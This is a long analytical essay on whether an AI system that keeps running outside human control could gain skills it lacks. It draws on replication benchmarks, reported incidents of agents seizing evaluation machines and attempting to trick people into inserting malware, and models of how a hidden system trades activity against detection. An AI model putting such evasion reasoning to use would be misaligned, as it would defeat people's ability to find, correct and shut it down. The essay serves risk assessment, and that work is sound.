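# Could an AI system acquire the skills it lacks by staying in operation long enough?

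## What does the claim say, and what must be true for it to hold?

Persistent autonomous operation, or persistence for short, means that an AI system keeps itself running for weeks or longer without human support and despite attempts to stop it. Some writers on AI risk think this ability could substitute for all the others. A system that keeps running unnoticed would have time to gather money and computing power, to practise, and to learn skills it lacked at the start. On this view, it hardly matters whether the system begins with any skill at hacking, persuasion or biology.

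Developers and government institutes test AI systems for dangerous skills before release, and they take a low score as reassurance that a system is safe. If the claim is right, that reassurance is justified only while somebody can still switch the system off.

### What it is that keeps running

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. They are stored in files, and anyone with the files and powerful enough hardware can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these files for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies afterward.

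A model on its own can only respond, so to act it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to use them. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes agents of this kind with a typical loop. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model writes some reasoning and an action, such as a command to run on a computer. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the text the model will see next, and repeats the cycle.

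A copy is one running instance of a system, with its own memory and surroundings. Two copies of one model have the same weights but may have nothing else in common. For example, one might have the password to a bank account that the other lacks. Time can be counted per copy or across all copies. A thousand copies that each run for thirty days accumulate about 82 years of running time in total, but whether that amounts to anything close to 82 years of experience depends on how well they share what they learn.

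The distinction between model and scaffold matters because a system can get better at something while its weights stay the same. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat every reported result as the product of four things: the model, the scaffold (which they call the harness), the environment, and the person or institution that delegates authority. They cite SWE-agent, a coding system whose designers wrote commands and feedback for a model, as evidence that nobody can credit a score to the weights alone. In persistent autonomous operation, the fourth element is missing because either nobody delegated the authority or somebody has tried to take it back.

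Zhu and Cai also distinguish six kinds of persistence. Task persistence lets work pause and resume. Episodic memory keeps observations from one encounter to the next. Skill persistence preserves working procedures from earlier tasks, and authority persistence keeps credentials or permissions valid after the original job ends. The other two preserve the state of a conversation and the state of the surrounding world. A system can have one kind without the others. Voyager, an agent that explored the video game Minecraft, saved the programs it wrote in a library and reused them, so it had skill persistence, but it had no authority to act outside the game. A scheduled script with a valid password has lasting authority but doesn't learn.

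The claim about time requires several of these at once, as well as a process that keeps running. Zhu and Cai judge that the public evidence is much stronger for bounded episodes than for obligations that last weeks or months. They also caution that the "time horizon" figures researchers publish for AI systems measure the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes in half of its attempts, not how long it could run unattended.

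### From a test to a point of no return

The idea took shape in work on testing. Kinniment and colleagues belonged to the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group; the team later became the separate organisation METR. They gave a name to the bundle of skills with which a system could look after itself: autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability to acquire resources, create working copies of oneself and adapt to new obstacles without human help. By Kinniment and colleagues' definition ARA is a matter of degree and has four parts, each of which the system must manage unaided:

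- earning an income, whether from honest freelance jobs or from crime online;
- turning that income, or anything else it holds, into extra computing power;
- setting up its own weights and scaffold on new machines, and improving itself;
- noticing that a strategy has failed and taking up another.

ARA overlaps with persistence but is distinct from it, because ARA is a set of abilities and persistence is the length of time a system stays in operation. A system with every ARA skill might be shut down within hours if the owner of its first server is paying attention, while a much simpler program could run for years on a machine that nobody monitors. Kinniment and colleagues also deliberately left escape from a developer's control out of the definition of ARA, because a system wouldn't need to escape on its own if somebody leaked or stole its weights.

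Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, three built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, on twelve tasks they considered easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent was told to obtain a student's login through a fraudulent email (the student had agreed to take part), but it researched a different person with the same name. When a model refused a step, a human overseer rewrote the refusal and let the run continue, so the trials measured ability rather than willingness. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from ARA, but that they could not rule it out for the next generation of models based on these tests.

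The passage closest to the claim about time is their explanation of why ARA would matter. Once a system can multiply outside human control, they argue, people have to consider what it might do with "years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies". The copies could spend money to increase their numbers, retrain themselves, write better scaffolds, perhaps train more advanced successors, and work specifically on skills such as designing bioweapons. A tester who finds no such skill today therefore cannot rule out that the system will have it in two years. This is weaker than saying that the system will acquire the skill given enough time, and the claim needs something close to that stronger statement.

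No laboratory can test for ARA by watching a system avoid shutdown for years or amass billions of dollars. Evaluators who sketched a more concrete threshold in 2023 therefore made four assumptions in the system's favour. They assumed that a system that can go from one copy to a few can go on to many, and that its resilience against people trying to stop it need only be plausible. They also assumed that the world changes about as much as it might in a year. A website might close and a few banks might tighten their checks, but the world's banks would not all start to demand that customers appear in person. Finally, where a real trial would be unsafe or illegal, the tester assumes favourable circumstances.

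These assumptions are generous, so a system that fails under them would probably fail in the wild too. Passing is much weaker evidence that a system would succeed there, because the assumptions remove most of what makes staying in operation hard. For plausible resilience, the sketch required a system to be either hard to notice or able to draw computing power from many unrelated places, with copies that differ enough that discovering one would not expose the rest. It included little evidence that either would be enough.

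The sketch also ranked tasks by difficulty, and this ranking matters more to the claim than the threshold does. Tasks near the easy end included opening an account with a cloud provider and repairing a broken software installation. A website contract worth about 2,000 dollars and simple retraining of a small model were borderline. A harder kind of retraining was clearly beyond the threshold. In it, the system picks its own data and improves an agent by more than half of what a team of specialists could manage in a month. A system could therefore meet the ARA threshold and still be poor at serious self-improvement, the ability that, under the claim, it would gain by staying in operation.

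By 2024 advocates of an international treaty against such systems had turned the worry into an argument about irreversibility, which begins with a break-even condition. If a suitable processor costs one dollar an hour to rent, a copy that can earn slightly more than that around the clock pays for itself and eventually for another copy, and the numbers grow until something limits them. If the model is also open-weight, removing it from the big cloud companies would still leave private machines on which a person could restart it or a dormant copy could wait. Switching off the internet would starve cities, since their supplies depend on it. Because the system needs to persist in only one place to spread again, the advocates conclude that ARA with full powers of adaptation is a point of no return, though they allow that early, clumsy versions might be stoppable. They also expect natural selection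 to build up capability and self-preserving behaviour over the generations, because copies that are better at staying in operation leave more successors.

The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. It is well known that nobody can delete every copy of a popular file, and this already holds for open-weight models. But none of those models has become more capable just by being stored, because only a running system can learn. The step from survival to growing skill depends entirely on selection, which works only if successors differ and their own successors inherit those differences.

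Experiments reported in October 2026 bear on this argument. Geo News, in *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), described an Anthropic research post on how self-replicating AI might form a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned a month earlier that this could happen to "the entire internet" within a year or sooner. In Anthropic's tests, models with 30 billion parameters (weights) or fewer could already perform many of the separate tasks of replication, and copied themselves across a simplified network, but they struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic suggested that small models might do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than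 a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario reasonable to consider but cautioned against reading it as a prediction. Both reactions are compatible with the results, which show that models can copy themselves on a test network but not how long the copies would last if people tried to remove them.

### Which cases have occurred

Newspapers in 2026 used "rogue AI" for events that had little in common. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's computers, by technical means or by trickery. Breaking out is getting past the limits of the environment where an operator has placed the system. After a full escape, the system would keep running where its developer cannot reach it. In insider infiltration,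 the system would stay where it is and misuse the access its ordinary work gives it.

Breaking in and breaking out have both happened. Sourbut's running example is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2023 work on ARA, has lectured on the same attack. In Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he describes how agents that OpenAI was testing ended up in control of the cluster of machines that ran their evaluation. He thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, except that the agents didn't aim to take over or see humans as obstacles. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes another case, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to trick real people into putting malware into an open-source software project during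 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Sourbut judges that full escape and insider infiltration, by contrast, "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". Persistence mostly applies to these cases, because an agent that breaks out of its test environment during an evaluation still runs on its developer's electricity, and the developer can end the run. The claim therefore concerns a situation Sourbut knows no examples of, so the evidence has to come from examining the parts of the claim.

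In a case of insider infiltration, a system hidden inside a company would run on hardware the company pays for, so it would have human support of a sort. "Without human support" therefore has to mean without anyone's knowing help, or the definition would exclude one of the likelier places to hide. Persistence could also begin without a full escape. A person could start an open-weight model, give it a little money and leave it to run on its own.

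### The five premises

Written out as an argument, the claim has five premises:

1. The system can keep running with the skills it has at the start.
2. Running time yields resources, chiefly money and computing power.
3. Time and resources yield skills that the system lacked.
4. The system keeps what it gains.
5. Its surroundings do not change faster than it improves.

Survival depends on the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a system still running is found and stopped, or fails. Small risks accumulate, so at a steady one percent a day, a system has about a 74 percent chance of lasting thirty days and under a 3 percent chance of lasting a year. For human intruders, security firms track a related measure called dwell time, the time between an intrusion into a computer system and its discovery. If the survival premise is false, the system stops before it can acquire the skills it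 lacks.

According to the claim, a persistent system needs no other dangerous skill at the start. But if staying in operation already requires competent hacking, fraud and deception, then "persistence" is just a name for those skills, and the claim is trivially true.

Without resources, a system might run indefinitely and still achieve little. It could be a single copy on a forgotten server that covers its costs or costs nothing to run. Growth can also make a system less likely to survive, because customers, payments and rented machines all give people a reason to investigate it.

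The premise about learning depends on the skill gap, the difference between what a system can do now and what a given goal requires. Practice may narrow some gaps, but others require something that running longer does not provide, such as a laboratory bench or a training run that only a large company could afford. If the gap stays open, the system has money and machines but no new abilities. It could use the money to hire people, and would then need fewer skills of its own. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where software agents can post paid tasks for human workers. But the system would still lack the skills it hired people for, and each of those people could witness what it was doing.

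The premise requires persistent learning, meaning improvement that outlasts the session in which it was gained, whether stored in weights, notes or tools. Without it, a system could run for a year and retain no more than a day's experience. This requirement is easy to overlook because people remember most of what they practise. The simplest agents of 2023 did not meet it, because the scaffold dropped their earliest actions when the history grew too long for the model to read. If the system runs as several copies, they may also drift, meaning that they grow more different in memory, skills, behaviour or goals. Each copy may then keep its own gains without the group sharing them, and the copies may no longer have a common aim.

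Even a system that learns and remembers can fall behind if defenders, competitors and ordinary software improve faster. Its hazard rate then rises and its skill gap widens, even though it improves every month. Critics of the idea that ARA is a threat emphasize this point most, because an escaped system would have to match the progress of the leading laboratories with far less computing power. The 2023 threshold mostly assumed that the system would not fall behind in this way.

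The argument needs all five premises to be true. If, for illustration, each had an 80 percent chance of being true given that the ones before it were, the whole argument would have a 33 percent chance of holding. The premises also interact. Money can buy replacement machines, which lowers the hazard rate, and new skills can bring in more money. This loop makes the claim attractive to its proponents, but it can also run in reverse, when a system loses a machine, then the income from it, and then the means to replace it.

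### Helping, sufficing, mattering most

People who say that persistence is what matters may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The weakest version of the claim is that, other things equal, a system that runs longer has a better chance of acquiring a given skill. This version requires the premises to hold only sometimes and in part. Few people would dispute it, and a developer or a government can learn very little from it about how worried to be.

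A much stronger claim is that any system able to keep itself running will eventually acquire the skills it lacks. This claim needs every premise, and it is false as a universal statement, because an ordinary computer worm can survive for years on neglected machines without learning anything. A defender can fairly reply that the claim was always about systems able to learn, but then the system must also have the ability to learn and retain what it learns from the start.

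Whether persistence matters more than any other skill depends on what the system can already do and what its goal is. A fast learner that people reliably find and shut down within a day would gain more from lasting longer than from any other skill, while a durable program that cannot learn would gain nothing from another ten years. The goal matters because it determines how much running time the system needs, and a harm that takes an hour to inflict needs only an hour. Whether persistence is the most valuable skill is also a separate question from whether it is sufficient. It could be the most valuable single skill and still not be enough, or it could eventually be enough while some other skill mattered more within any period that people care about.

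The word "eventually" in the bold claim sets no time limit. A system that would need four hundred years to close its skill gap would satisfy the claim, but it should worry nobody. To judge whether a system has enough time, one can compare how fast it learns with how soon people are likely to find it.

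## When does more running time turn into more skill?

A small model makes that comparison exact. This illustration uses invented numbers, because nobody has measured how fast a hidden AI system learns or how often people find one, but it can show how learning speed, risk and time trade off against one another.

### A steady learner at a steady risk

Suppose a system has to close a skill gap of K points before it can do some particular thing. It gains r points a week, so it needs K/r weeks. Suppose too that its hazard rate h never changes, so a system that is two years old runs the same risk in the coming week as one that started yesterday. Its chance of lasting t weeks is then exp(−ht), where exp is the exponential function. Its chance P of lasting long enough to close the gap is:

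P = exp(−hK/r)

Let K be 100 points, r be 1 point a week and h be 2 percent a week. The system needs 100 weeks, nearly two years, and P is about 14 percent. The average system in this model runs for 1/h weeks, which is 50 here, so this system has to last twice as long as average. This ratio of the time needed to the average lifetime is hK/r.

Halving the hazard rate h doubles the average lifetime to 100 weeks and raises P to about 37 percent. Doubling the learning rate r cuts the time needed to 50 weeks and also raises P to about 37 percent. Persistence matters no more than learning speed in this model, because h and r enter the formula only as a ratio. If the system doesn't learn at all, r is zero and so is P, however low the hazard rate.

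The claim that persistence is eventually enough amounts to assuming a hazard rate of exactly zero, which makes P equal to 1 for any learning rate above zero. With even a modest hazard rate, a slow learner almost always fails. At a tenth of a point a week, the system in the example would need 1,000 weeks, and its chance of lasting that long is about two in a billion.

### Growth, a receding goal and a ceiling

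A system that earns money can rent more machines and practise more, so its learning rate may rise over time. If the rate starts at r and grows at a rate g per week, the system gains r(exp(gt) − 1)/g of skill in t weeks. It therefore needs ln(1 + gK/r)/g weeks to gain K, where ln is the natural logarithm. With growth of 5 percent a week, the time needed falls from 100 weeks to about 36, and P rises to about 49 percent. Doubling the gap would add only 12 weeks, because by about week 36 the system is learning six times as fast as at the start.

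The calculation assumes that a larger operation is no easier to find. If every extra machine adds as much risk as the first, the hazard rate grows in proportion to the learning rate. The system still finishes in 36 weeks, but it runs the same total risk as it would without growing, so P is back at 14 percent. Growth improves the odds only if the learning rate rises faster than the hazard rate.

Growth may also produce more of the same activity without new ability. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, examined attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2008 and found that attacks led to growth, which led to more frequent attacks. The severity of an attack, however, did not depend on the group's size or experience. Human groups are an imperfect guide to software, but the finding is a reason to doubt that resources raise r for every skill alike.

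The goal can also move as defenders improve. If their improvement adds half a point a week to the gap, a system that gains one point a week closes it by only half a point a week. It then needs 200 weeks, and P falls to about 2 percent. If their improvement adds a full point a week, the system never closes the gap. Adding half a point a week has little effect on a system whose learning rate compounds at 5 percent, which needs about 39 weeks instead of 36. To hold back such a system, the goal would have to move away at a compounding rate too.

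Finally, practice may have a ceiling. If practice can take the system to 80 points and no further, P is zero for a goal of 100, however long the system runs. A ceiling slightly above the goal is nearly as bad. Suppose the system starts by gaining one point a week, and its rate of gain stays proportional to the distance left to a ceiling of 120. It then needs about 215 weeks to reach 100 points, and P is about 1 percent.

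### What measured learning curves look like

A constant learning rate is the model's assumption that fits the evidence worst. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program run faster. Each session could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. They compared the best solution at each stage with solutions from other stages and sessions, and converted the results into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

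They also calculated the gain for an agent that learns nothing from its earlier work. Such an agent, which starts afresh each time and keeps its best attempt, gains exactly 400 points whenever its total number of tokens grows tenfold. Several of the real agents beat this rate early on, but their gains then shrank. With results pooled across all fourteen problems, every agent ended below the rate, so at that stage another hour in the same session added fewer points than an hour spent starting over.

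On one programming contest, the agents' scores leveled off within a day, while the best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook them. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the humans learned about the problem as they worked and that current coding agents do not. On one packing problem, dividing the tokens among three parallel sessions gave a better result than one long session or ten short ones.

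Other experiments found similar limits on shorter timescales. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents working on AI research tasks typically stopped improving after about nine hours and spent much of their remaining effort on retries, debugging and near-identical experiments. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that some agents got worse with longer runs (a negative r in the model), because the accumulated history interfered with their reasoning and they lost correct answers they had reached with less work.

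These plateaus differ widely from one benchmark to another, though, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). In one comparison without feedback, five of six models levelled off before the largest budget tested. When the researchers told the models their true scores, Anthropic's Opus models levelled off later, or not at all within the tested range. Newer models also gained faster on most benchmarks once they had begun to succeed.

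More time clearly helped in *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write training tasks for other models. When the researchers raised one agent's time limit from 45 to 180 minutes, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. Most of the gain came from getting the tasks' difficulty right, which the agent could do only by trying drafts on the target model and adjusting them. A longer run helps most when an agent keeps getting informative results from its environment, and a hidden system may have few safe ways to get them.

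All these experiments lasted hours or days, while the claim about running time concerns months or years. They also measured progress on set problems, which is narrower than acquiring a new skill and using it elsewhere. They do show that we can't assume an agent will keep progressing at its first-day rate.

The shape of the learning curve also determines whether survival or learning speed matters more. Suppose a system gains 50 points with each tenfold increase in time, first from week 1 to week 10 and then from week 10 to week 100. It reaches 100 points in week 100, like the steady learner. If it gained twice as much from each tenfold increase, it would reach 100 points in week 10. The table compares this case with the earlier ones, each starting from a hazard rate of 2 percent a week.

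| How skill grows | Weeks needed | P | P with half the hazard rate | P with twice the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily, by 1 point a week | 100 | 14% | 37% | 37% |
| At a rate that starts at 1 point a week and grows by 5% a week | 36 | 49% | 70% | 61% |
| By 1 point a week, while the goal recedes by 0.5 | 200 | 2% | 14% | 26% |
| By 50 points for each tenfold increase in time | 100 | 14% | 37% | 82% |

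Staying in operation longer helps more than learning faster only when learning accelerates. A slow start then matters little, because most of the learning happens in the final weeks and the system mainly has to still be running. When returns diminish or the level of skill required keeps rising, the system gains more from learning faster. The experiments on agents so far look more like diminishing returns, which is a reason against prioritizing persistence.

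### Hiding against learning

In practice, the activity that teaches a system something also makes it easier to notice. We have left this out so far by assuming that a system could learn faster without attracting more attention.

Let a be the system's activity, from 0 when it is dormant to 1 when it works at full capacity, and suppose it learns at a rate proportional to a. Let the hazard rate be h0 + ka², where h0 is the background risk the system faces even when idle, for example because somebody replaces an old server, and k sets how much risk activity adds. Because a is squared, the added risk is small at low activity and rises steeply as activity increases. If the gap would take 50 weeks to close at full activity, it takes 50/a weeks at activity level a, and the total risk over that time is 50(h0/a + ka).

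The term h0/a grows as the system becomes less active, because it learns more slowly and is exposed to the background risk for longer. The term ka grows with activity. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at an activity of √(h0/k).

With h0 = 0.005 and k = 0.02, the best activity level is one half. The system then needs 100 weeks at a hazard rate of 1 percent a week, and P is about 37 percent. At full activity it finishes in 50 weeks, but the hazard rate rises to 2.5 percent a week and P is about 29 percent. The most cautious strategy, a tenth of full activity, does worst. It lowers the hazard rate to about half a percent a week, but the system needs 500 weeks and P is about 7 percent.

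Extreme patience helps only if the background risk, h0, is close to zero. As h0 falls, the best level of activity falls too, and a system that took centuries could be almost sure of success. The idea of a system that waits silently until it is ready assumes these conditions, which require machines that nobody replaces, switches off or stops paying for.

Defenders can therefore lower P by raising either kind of risk. If routine replacement of old machines raised h0 fourfold, the best P would fall from 37 to 14 percent. Detection that made activity four times as risky would lower it by the same amount. More frequent replacement would raise the system's best activity level, while better detection would reduce it. If the goal receded, widening the gap by half a point a week, the best activity level would rise from 0.5 to about 0.8, but P would still be only about 20 percent.

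Ecologists have studied the same problem for decades, because an animal that feeds more also meets more predators. *General Results concerning the Trade-Off between Gaining Energy and Avoiding Predation* (1993) analyses an animal that must reach a fixed state, such as a certain body size. Under simple conditions, the animal's best policy is to minimise the risk of death per unit of growth, which is the calculation above with growth in place of skill. The paper also shows how this policy changes when food is uncertain or may run out early, or when risk depends on the animal's state.

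The rule has had some success with real animals. Gotceitas notes in *Foraging and predator avoidance* that it had predicted where fish chose to feed in conditions where models based on maximum energy intake commonly failed. Biro, Abrahams and colleagues (2006) showed the cost of fast growth by stocking whole lakes with trout. Domestic trout, bred for rapid growth, used rich but risky parts of the lake more than wild trout did. They always grew faster than wild trout, but they survived better only in lakes without predators and survived worse in lakes with them.

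Models of fish also give a reason for a hazard that accelerates with activity. In *Hormones as adaptive control systems in juvenile fish*, risk climbs more and more steeply as a fish feeds more, because the fish uses the safest places and times first. A hidden system would plausibly take its least conspicuous opportunities first too, though the exponent of 2 is still a guess.

In animals, the ratio of risk to growth is not always a good guide. In a model of salmon in *The geometry of reaction norms yields insights on classical fitness functions*, lifetime reproduction depended on growth and mortality only through their ratio when growth slowed toward a maximum size, but not when growth was linear. Krivan and Vrkoc (2000) found that the best level of risk can change with an animal's state, so that animals whose state is above a certain level move to safer and less profitable places. An AI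 system that has already gained much of what it needs might likewise become more careful, because it has more to lose.

The ecosystem model in *Dining in danger* assumes that a fish that is losing energy should ignore predators and eat as much as it can, because starvation is the more immediate danger. Similarly, a hidden AI system that could not cover its costs would have to earn money soon, even if doing so exposed it. Its lack of resources could therefore make it easier to find.

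Natural selection shaped the behaviour of fish over many generations. A single AI system would have to guess h0 and k, and it could not learn them well from its own experience, because the event it needs to learn about would end its run. It might hide too much or too little, and either mistake is harmful.

Waiting can also be worthwhile for a reason unrelated to learning. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled an attacker who has a way into somebody's computers and each year sees how much is at stake, then decides whether to use it or wait. "Stealth" is the chance that the method still works a year later if the attacker uses it, and "persistence" is the chance that it still works if the attacker holds it back. Persistence in this sense is a property of the method and is unrelated to how long a system runs.

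In one of their examples, the stakes each year are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, and using the method halves its chance of surviving the year. The attacker should use the method at once, even for a stake of 1, if it would have a 10 percent chance of surviving unused, but should wait for a stake of at least 4 if it would be certain to survive unused. Waiting helps most when use is likely to expose the method, an unused method is likely to survive, and the largest stakes are rare. If the stakes never change, as for a thief who sells stolen card numbers, there is no reason to wait.

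Nobody in this model becomes more skilful, but time still has value because better opportunities come along. This qualifies the result that running time is worthless when r is zero. A system that cannot learn may still be able to wait for an unusual moment when its existing skills are enough. Waiting helps only with goals that depend on opportunity, so this supports a narrower claim than the one about learning.

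### Hazards that change

Among other simplifications, the model treats skill as a single number, although a system may learn to write better code and be no closer to running a laboratory. It also follows only one copy, while a group of copies could survive the loss of any one of them. The simplification that affects the result most is the constant hazard rate, since real rates change over time or as the system gets better at surviving.

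The nearest evidence for AI agents concerns a different kind of failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Its success rate would then halve with every fixed increase in task length, and the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In METR's data, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they were a quarter to a sixth as long, which suggests that the risk is not constant across the whole set of tasks.

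Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra number for its shape. The hazard rate is constant if that number is 1, falls if it is lower and rises if it is higher. It was about 0.6 for the agents and about 0.37 for humans, so both seemed to become less likely to fail at any given moment the further they went into a task.

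Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that this conclusion does not follow. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and agents fail the hard ones early. The remaining tasks are easier on average, so the combined hazard rate appears to fall even if the rate within every task is constant or rising. Zhao looked at how often two runs of the same task both succeeded, which helps to separate the task's difficulty from the risk of failing partway. Zhao found no clear fall in the hazard rate within tasks in any of the main tests. For the five strongest models in the older of METR's two data sets, the results pointed to a rise. In the newer set, they depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

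Zhao's result depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and tasks may get harder faster than human working time suggests. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, also concluded that the risk of failure accelerates over long runs. Both papers are relevant to the part of the hazard rate that comes from the system breaking down by itself, but neither measures the chance that somebody finds a hidden system. Even when an agent fails a task, it can often try again.

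The shape matters a great deal over long periods. Suppose half of all systems last 35 weeks, as they do at a constant hazard rate of 2 percent a week. The chance of lasting 100 weeks is 14 percent at that constant rate, 27 percent with a shape of 0.6, and about 0.3 percent with a shape of 2. Large groups of systems could have similar records for the first few months but very different numbers of survivors after two years.

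Mixing also raises the odds of long survival. Suppose half of all systems run on closely monitored machines with a hazard rate of 3.5 percent a week, and half on neglected ones at 0.5 percent. The average at the start is still 2 percent, but about 32 percent of the systems last 100 weeks. Nearly all of those are on neglected machines, and none has become safer over time. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) explains the fall in human death rates after birth in the same way. In its model, each newborn carries some number of fatal "clocks", and the death rate falls because those who carry more die first. An observer who finds a system that has run for two years should therefore suspect that it is on a neglected machine at least as much as that it is good at hiding.

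What a system learns might also help it stay in operation. It could get better at repairing its software, keeping spare machines or judging which activities attract attention. Growth protects fish in a similar way. In *Climate warming causes life-history evolution in a model for Atlantic cod*, larger fish face less risk from predators, which also makes feeding less risky. If skill protects a system as size protects a fish, the system is at greatest risk in its first weeks.

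If the hazard rate starts at 2 percent a week and halves with every 20 points of skill, a system that learns one point a week has about a 57 percent chance of reaching 100 points, compared with 14 percent in the simple model, where the hazard rate stays at 2 percent. More than half of the total risk falls in the first 20 weeks. Halving the hazard rate during those weeks would raise the chance of success to about 66 percent, almost the same as halving it during the other 80 weeks. In the simple model, 20 weeks of protection would raise the chance of success by the same amount whenever they came.

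Early survival therefore becomes somewhat more important again, because a system that gets through the first months faces much less danger afterwards. Fast learning is still just as valuable. A system that learned twice as fast would spend half as long at each level of risk, and its chance of success would rise to about 76 percent, the same as if its hazard rate were halved throughout. A system that started with these survival skills would face less early danger, but it would have begun with more than the bare ability to keep running.

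## What skills does staying in operation require, and do present systems have them?

The calculations so far assigned a hazard rate to a system already in operation. That rate depends partly on the surroundings, such as how often somebody replaces the machine, and partly on what the system can do for itself. A system that cannot repair its own software will eventually stop even if nobody is looking for it. The survival premise holds only if a system can keep its hazard rate low before it has had time to learn how.

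A company's staff look after the software it runs. A system running on its own has to do that work, most of which falls into six categories.

| What survival demands | What the system has to do | When the demand is small |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Find machines large enough to run the model, and replace those it loses | A person has already started the model on their own machine |
| Installation | Get the model and scaffold working on unfamiliar hardware | The system never moves |
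| Payment | Cover rent and electricity | Somebody else pays the bill and doesn't check it |
| Repair | Cope with full disks, expired passwords and updates that break its software | Nothing on the machine changes |
| Recovery from failure | Notice its own mistakes and restart after a crash | An ordinary program restarts it automatically |
| Resistance to removal | Stay in operation when people try to stop it | Nobody looks very hard |

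The amount of skill required depends on where the system runs. An open-weight model left running on a forgotten spare computer needs almost none, while a system that loses its machine every week and has to break into another needs nearly all of the skills listed. Our definition of persistence includes attempts to stop the system, so the demand in the last row never fully disappears, but a system can meet it through luck if the attempts are half-hearted.

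The skills required also depend on what the system has to copy. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that a capable model's weights are very large files and that some commercial laboratories have begun to guard against their removal. An agent could instead copy something much smaller, such as the text of its instructions and memory, and use a model that runs elsewhere. Installation is then far easier, but whoever runs the model can cut the agent off.

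### The circularity objection

These demands strengthen the objection that "persistence" may just be a name for other dangerous skills. A system that can find its own machines, pay for them and keep them while people try to remove it can already earn money or break into computers. It can also plan around failures and probably deceive people. The argument that persistence leads to dangerous skills would then be circular, because it would assume many of the skills that the extra time was meant to provide.

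If the objection is right and survival takes competent hacking, developers who test for hacking will get a warning before any system can survive alone, so a low score on those tests is reassuring after all.

Defenders of the claim can answer that the skills needed to survive may fall far short of those needed for a catastrophe. In announcing its *RepliBench* tests, the UK's AI Security Institute described possible results of autonomous replication ranging from a minor annoyance, such as a malicious spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. A spam bot that nobody can remove has survived, but it is nowhere near able to design a weapon.

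Suppose that, on the earlier model's points scale, a goal requires 120 points of skill and a system needs 20 to stay in operation. A system that can only just survive would then have to gain the other 100 points while running. If survival takes 100 points, such a system has only 20 left to gain. At one point a week and a steady hazard rate of 2 percent a week, the system that starts at 100 has about a 67 percent chance of reaching the goal, compared with 14 percent for the one that starts at 20. A higher survival threshold therefore means that fewer systems persist, but those that do start close to the goal because of the skills they gained in training.

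The threshold probably differs by goal. The objection is strongest for a large cyberattack, which draws on the same skills that a system would use to take over machines for itself. It has little force for a goal that depends on biology, because keeping a server running requires no biology. But for the same reason, staying in operation would give the system no practice in biology.

The objection refutes the literal claim that no other skill is needed, except where the surroundings are so lax that survival takes hardly any skill. The weaker claim that remains is that a system needs only enough skill to survive, which may be much less than its goal requires. Since 2023, researchers have tested AI systems for some of the skills that survival requires.

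### RepliBench in 2025

The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested in 2023 could complete only the easiest tasks. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides autonomous replication into four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, copying the model onto new computers, and keeping it running there for long periods. The benchmark has 20 families of tasks. The abstract puts the total at 86 tasks, while AISI's announcement gives both 65 and 86.

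The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of nine. This is a lenient standard for survival, because a model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time has about an even chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. A hidden system could safely repeat a failed installation, but a failed attempt to pass a bank's checks might alert somebody.

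In RepliBench, models did best on tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as navigating cloud providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but every model failed the test based on financial companies' identity checks. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably, which is the part of the benchmark closest to survival.

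Even the persistence tasks measured survival only indirectly. In one, an agent had to build a control system for a network of machines to a fixed specification. It could pass by building the system correctly, and the task did not test whether the system would survive a month of attempts to take it down.

Black and colleagues listed the skills they considered necessary for a model to replicate by itself. Failing at one is therefore evidence that a model cannot do so, but succeeding at all of them would not prove that it can. Some of the failures may also have had little to do with ability. AISI observed models that claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, refused after noticing that they were in a simulation, or stopped early despite instructions to continue.

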